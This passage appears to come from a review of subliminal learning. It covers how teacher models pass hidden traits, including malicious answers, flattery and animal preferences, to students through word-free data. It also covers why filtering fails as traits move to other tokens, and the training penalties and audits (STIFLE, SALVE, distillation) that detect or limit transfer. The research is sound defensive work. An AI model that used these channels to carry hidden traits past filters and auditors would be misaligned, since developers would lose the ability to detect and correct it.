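| One teacher affects every student and another affects none | The teachers differ in how well they pass on the trait |
| One kind of student acquires the trait from every teacher | That base model is unusually responsive |
| Trait and placebo students change by the same amount | The training or the type of data caused the change, and the trait did not |
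| No group changes | Any transfer is too small for this experiment to detect |

The last result is the easiest to overinterpret. If none of six datasets transfers the trait, the chance that a seventh would do so could still be as high as 39%, because at that rate, six failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

A null result in one teacher-student pair can also reflect the student instead of the teacher. Liu and colleagues had a Qwen teacher write number lists under a prompt that made it malicious. Qwen students trained on these lists gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time, but Llama students did so only 0.4% of the time. Llama students also rarely gave malicious answers when the malicious teacher was a Llama model (0.8%), so even a test within one model family would have been misleading. Tang and colleagues found that teachers made from Pythia-160M's checkpoint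 at step 85,000 had less effect on students from that checkpoint than on students from later ones. A dataset that looked harmless with a developer's current model could therefore cause trouble if reused to train the next one.

### Why filtering the text is not enough

Filtering takes little effort, and it works against answers that openly express a trait. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested what happens when a filter removes subtler traces. They gave two small models prompts for 16 traits (eight animals and eight emotions), then had these teachers write lists in six formats without words, such as numbers, punctuation and DNA-like strings. They identified the character that each teacher overused most compared with a neutral teacher, such as an 8 as the second digit, then banned it and had the teacher write new lists.

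The researchers found an overused character to ban in 131 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format. In 102 of these, another character became overused after the ban. This did not happen in any of the 24 runs with neutral prompts. When the researchers banned all digits, a teacher that loved snails began to write "snail". When they banned that word, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned "sna", it wrote words such as "snill" and "snoo".

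Teachers that had acquired the trait through fine-tuning, by contrast, did not overuse any characters beyond the noise level. When the researchers banned a format's own symbols, the trait showed up mainly in the first fragment of the animal's name, and when they banned that fragment, the trait no longer appeared that way. Kim and Choi conclude that a prompted model holds the trait as a broad concept, while their fine-tuning taught something closer to a bias towards one token. Results from prompted teachers may therefore not apply well to fine-tuned ones, and results from fine-tuned teachers probably also depend on the fine-tuning recipe.

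Students do not necessarily learn the differences that remain visible in their teachers' text, so the amount of visible difference a filter removes can be a misleading measure of how well it works. The widest ban left the character frequencies in a raven-lover's and a snail-lover's lists 81% as different as before, yet it cut transfer to students to a quarter of its earlier level. Prompted teachers also wrote larger numbers if their animal was large or fast, which could have carried the preference to students, but transfer did not change when the researchers made the two teachers' numbers equal in average size.

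Kim and Choi also altered a small set of the teacher's internal components that write the trait into its output. This halved transfer, while altering the same number of randomly chosen components had no detectable effect. The widest ban reduced transfer more, but this method let the teacher keep writing ordinary numbers. It requires knowing what the trait is and having access to the teacher's weights.

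Rewording the data does not reliably prevent the transfer either. Yanagisawa and colleagues replaced the requests in the training data with paraphrases, and in many cases the students still acquired the preference. With soft labels, the teacher's probabilities can also transmit the trait however the text is filtered. Madl (2026) adds in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that leaving a target's name out of the training signal does not remove a preference for it, because related tokens can carry the preference instead.

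### Limiting transfer during training

Another approach is to restrict how the student changes. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose what they call liminal training, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ b(v) log [b(v)/s(v)], summed over all tokens v

Here b(v) and s(v) are the probabilities that the original base model and the student give to token v. The formula omits a setting that smooths these probabilities. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to 0. This is soft-label distillation with the original base model as a second teacher whose influence fades. The developer can use this method without knowing the trait.

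The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The table gives average changes in percentage points from before training, with the animal's probability averaged over the whole of training:

| | Neutral teacher | Biased teacher, ordinary training | Biased teacher, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's probability, number lists | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Animal's probability, maths solutions | −0.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
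| Accuracy on maths problems | 25.2 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The averages look excellent, but some individual results were weaker. Llama 3 gained 34.8 points in maths accuracy with ordinary training and only 27.5 with liminal training. When Gemma was trained on maths solutions, the animal's probability still rose by 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 without the penalty. The method needs moderately more computation because each training step also runs the base model on the same text. The researchers tried freezing some of the student's layers instead, but this only partly reduced transfer, and maths accuracy fell more as they froze more layers.

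The timing of the penalty made a large difference in a further experiment, in which a small Qwen model trained on maths solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French. After ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time on average, and its maths accuracy rose from 29.3% to 59.1%. Liminal training kept the French rate at the original 5.5% and raised accuracy to 51.8%. Applying the penalty only in the last pass resulted in a French rate of 39.1% and accuracy of 42.0%. A constant penalty suppressed French, but accuracy reached only 38.2%.

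Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably get misalignment to transfer in their models, so they could not test whether the method stops it. Liu and colleagues did obtain malicious students, and their penalty is narrower. They first estimate the direction in which a known trait would move the student's probabilities on a fixed set of test answers. If δ is how far the student has moved in that direction and τ is the amount of movement that normal variation would produce, then

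loss = ordinary loss + 0.05 · max(0, |δ| − τ)²

The student can change freely in every other way. The method reduced malicious answers from about 30% to 6%. In Qwen, it also reduced a preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and a preference for whales from 48.1% to 0.3%. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed in Qwen. In Llama, it fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments, a noticeable loss given that only the preference for owls had transferred much.

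Liu and colleagues also tried a general penalty for moving away from the base model. It lowered accuracy by 8.8 points when it reduced malicious answers to 9.9%, and by 12.3 points when it reduced them to 3.6%. These results favour the narrow penalty, but the researchers varied only the general penalty's strength and not its timing, which mattered so much in the French experiment. The narrow penalty's result for malicious answers had a standard deviation of 5 points over three seeds, so a single run could be much worse than the average. The narrow penalty's main limitation is that it controls only traits the developer has thought of.

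### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Egan and colleagues developed a method for unknown traits, called STIFLE. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait leaves much the same mark on everything the teacher writes, whereas the skills a student learns vary from task to task. The developer has one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each and records how the weights changed. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is a table describing how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated trait direction is

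direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction and by 1, 5 and 9 in another. The averages are 1 and 5, but dividing by the variances gives 150 and about 0.5, so the small, steady change ranks higher.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, news summaries and maths. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In the examples they highlight, which cover owls and butterflies on five tasks, there was always a removal strength that eliminated the preference without harming task performance. Pushing the weights far along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could use this method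 to identify the trait.

The method requires an additional dataset and fine-tuning run for every task, and all the tests used animal preferences, one model and rank-8 adapters. Egan and colleagues stress that it always returns some direction, whether or not an unwanted trait exists. Removing whatever is most consistent could also remove a good teacher's politeness or honesty, so developers need to interpret the direction before they delete it.

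A developer can also examine a dataset before training any student on it. The prompt-recovery method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, called SALVE, works in three steps:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt and trains them, with the model's weights frozen, until the model predicts the dataset well.
2. It asks the model to state its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
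3. It builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions that best predict a sample of 256 examples.

In 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the search produced a prompt that named the animal. When the researchers gave these prompts to the model, it named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the teachers' real prompts. An earlier method that also has the model put vectors into words succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other text-search methods never succeeded. The search scores up to 768 candidate prompts per run, which is a lot of computation for one dataset, but it gives the developer a sentence that anyone can read.

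SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. On preference data selected to make models flattering or malicious, it recovered revealing prompts for most student models, though some runs returned nothing useful. The prompts can also include invented details. For example, one about flattery went on to discuss carbohydrates. Researchers had purposely built all the datasets with hidden effects, so how well the method works on ordinary training data is still unknown.

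Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, start from a finished student instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B students that preferred owls or the soft drink Fanta but mentioned them only when the subject came up. To expose the preference, they distilled each student into a frozen copy of its base model with a very small adapter, equivalent to 16 extra tokens at the start of the text. An adapter this small can't copy everything, so it tends to learn the student's most consistent difference from the base model. The model with the adapter then expresses the preference even on unrelated subjects.

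An automated auditor called Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of 30 sessions with the original student and 70% with the small adapter. For Fanta, the figures were 33% and 100%. In Qwen3, identification rates rose from 12% to 40% and from 8% to 47%. Larger adapters worked much worse because they also copied the student's tendency not to reveal the preference. The developer needs the base model and the student's output probabilities, and should try several adapter sizes. Petri's instructions were also tailored to finding preferences, so its search was partly guided.

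Madl warns that no single audit suits every case. Some traits pass from teacher to student through relationships between tokens in the output vocabulary, and others through the network's internal computation. A check designed for the first kind can miss a trait of the second kind. Madl uses students of placebo teachers to work out how often a check raises a false alarm, and the placebo students in the developer's experiment could serve the same purpose.

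### What a different base model does and does not buy

For number lists, using a student with a different base model from the teacher's is one of the most effective protections available. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen students of malicious teachers almost never gave malicious answers unless the teacher was also a Qwen model. The protection is incomplete, since Tang and colleagues measured small gains between unrelated models.

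The protection is much weaker for text with some meaning, which is what most developers train on. Aden-Ali and colleagues passed dispositions between model families by selecting ordinary answers, and in the French experiment a visible habit passed easily from an OpenAI model to a Qwen student. A reader would notice the French but might miss a slight tendency to flatter.

Soft labels also weaken the protection, since Tang and colleagues found that they passed preferences between most of the different base models tested. They work best when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, which limits how different a base model the developer can choose.

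A new base model also brings its own dispositions, as the cross-tuning experiment showed for cognitive biases. Some of these dispositions may appear only after fine-tuning. A developer who changes the base to avoid a teacher's hidden trait therefore has to test the new student for traits the teacher never had.
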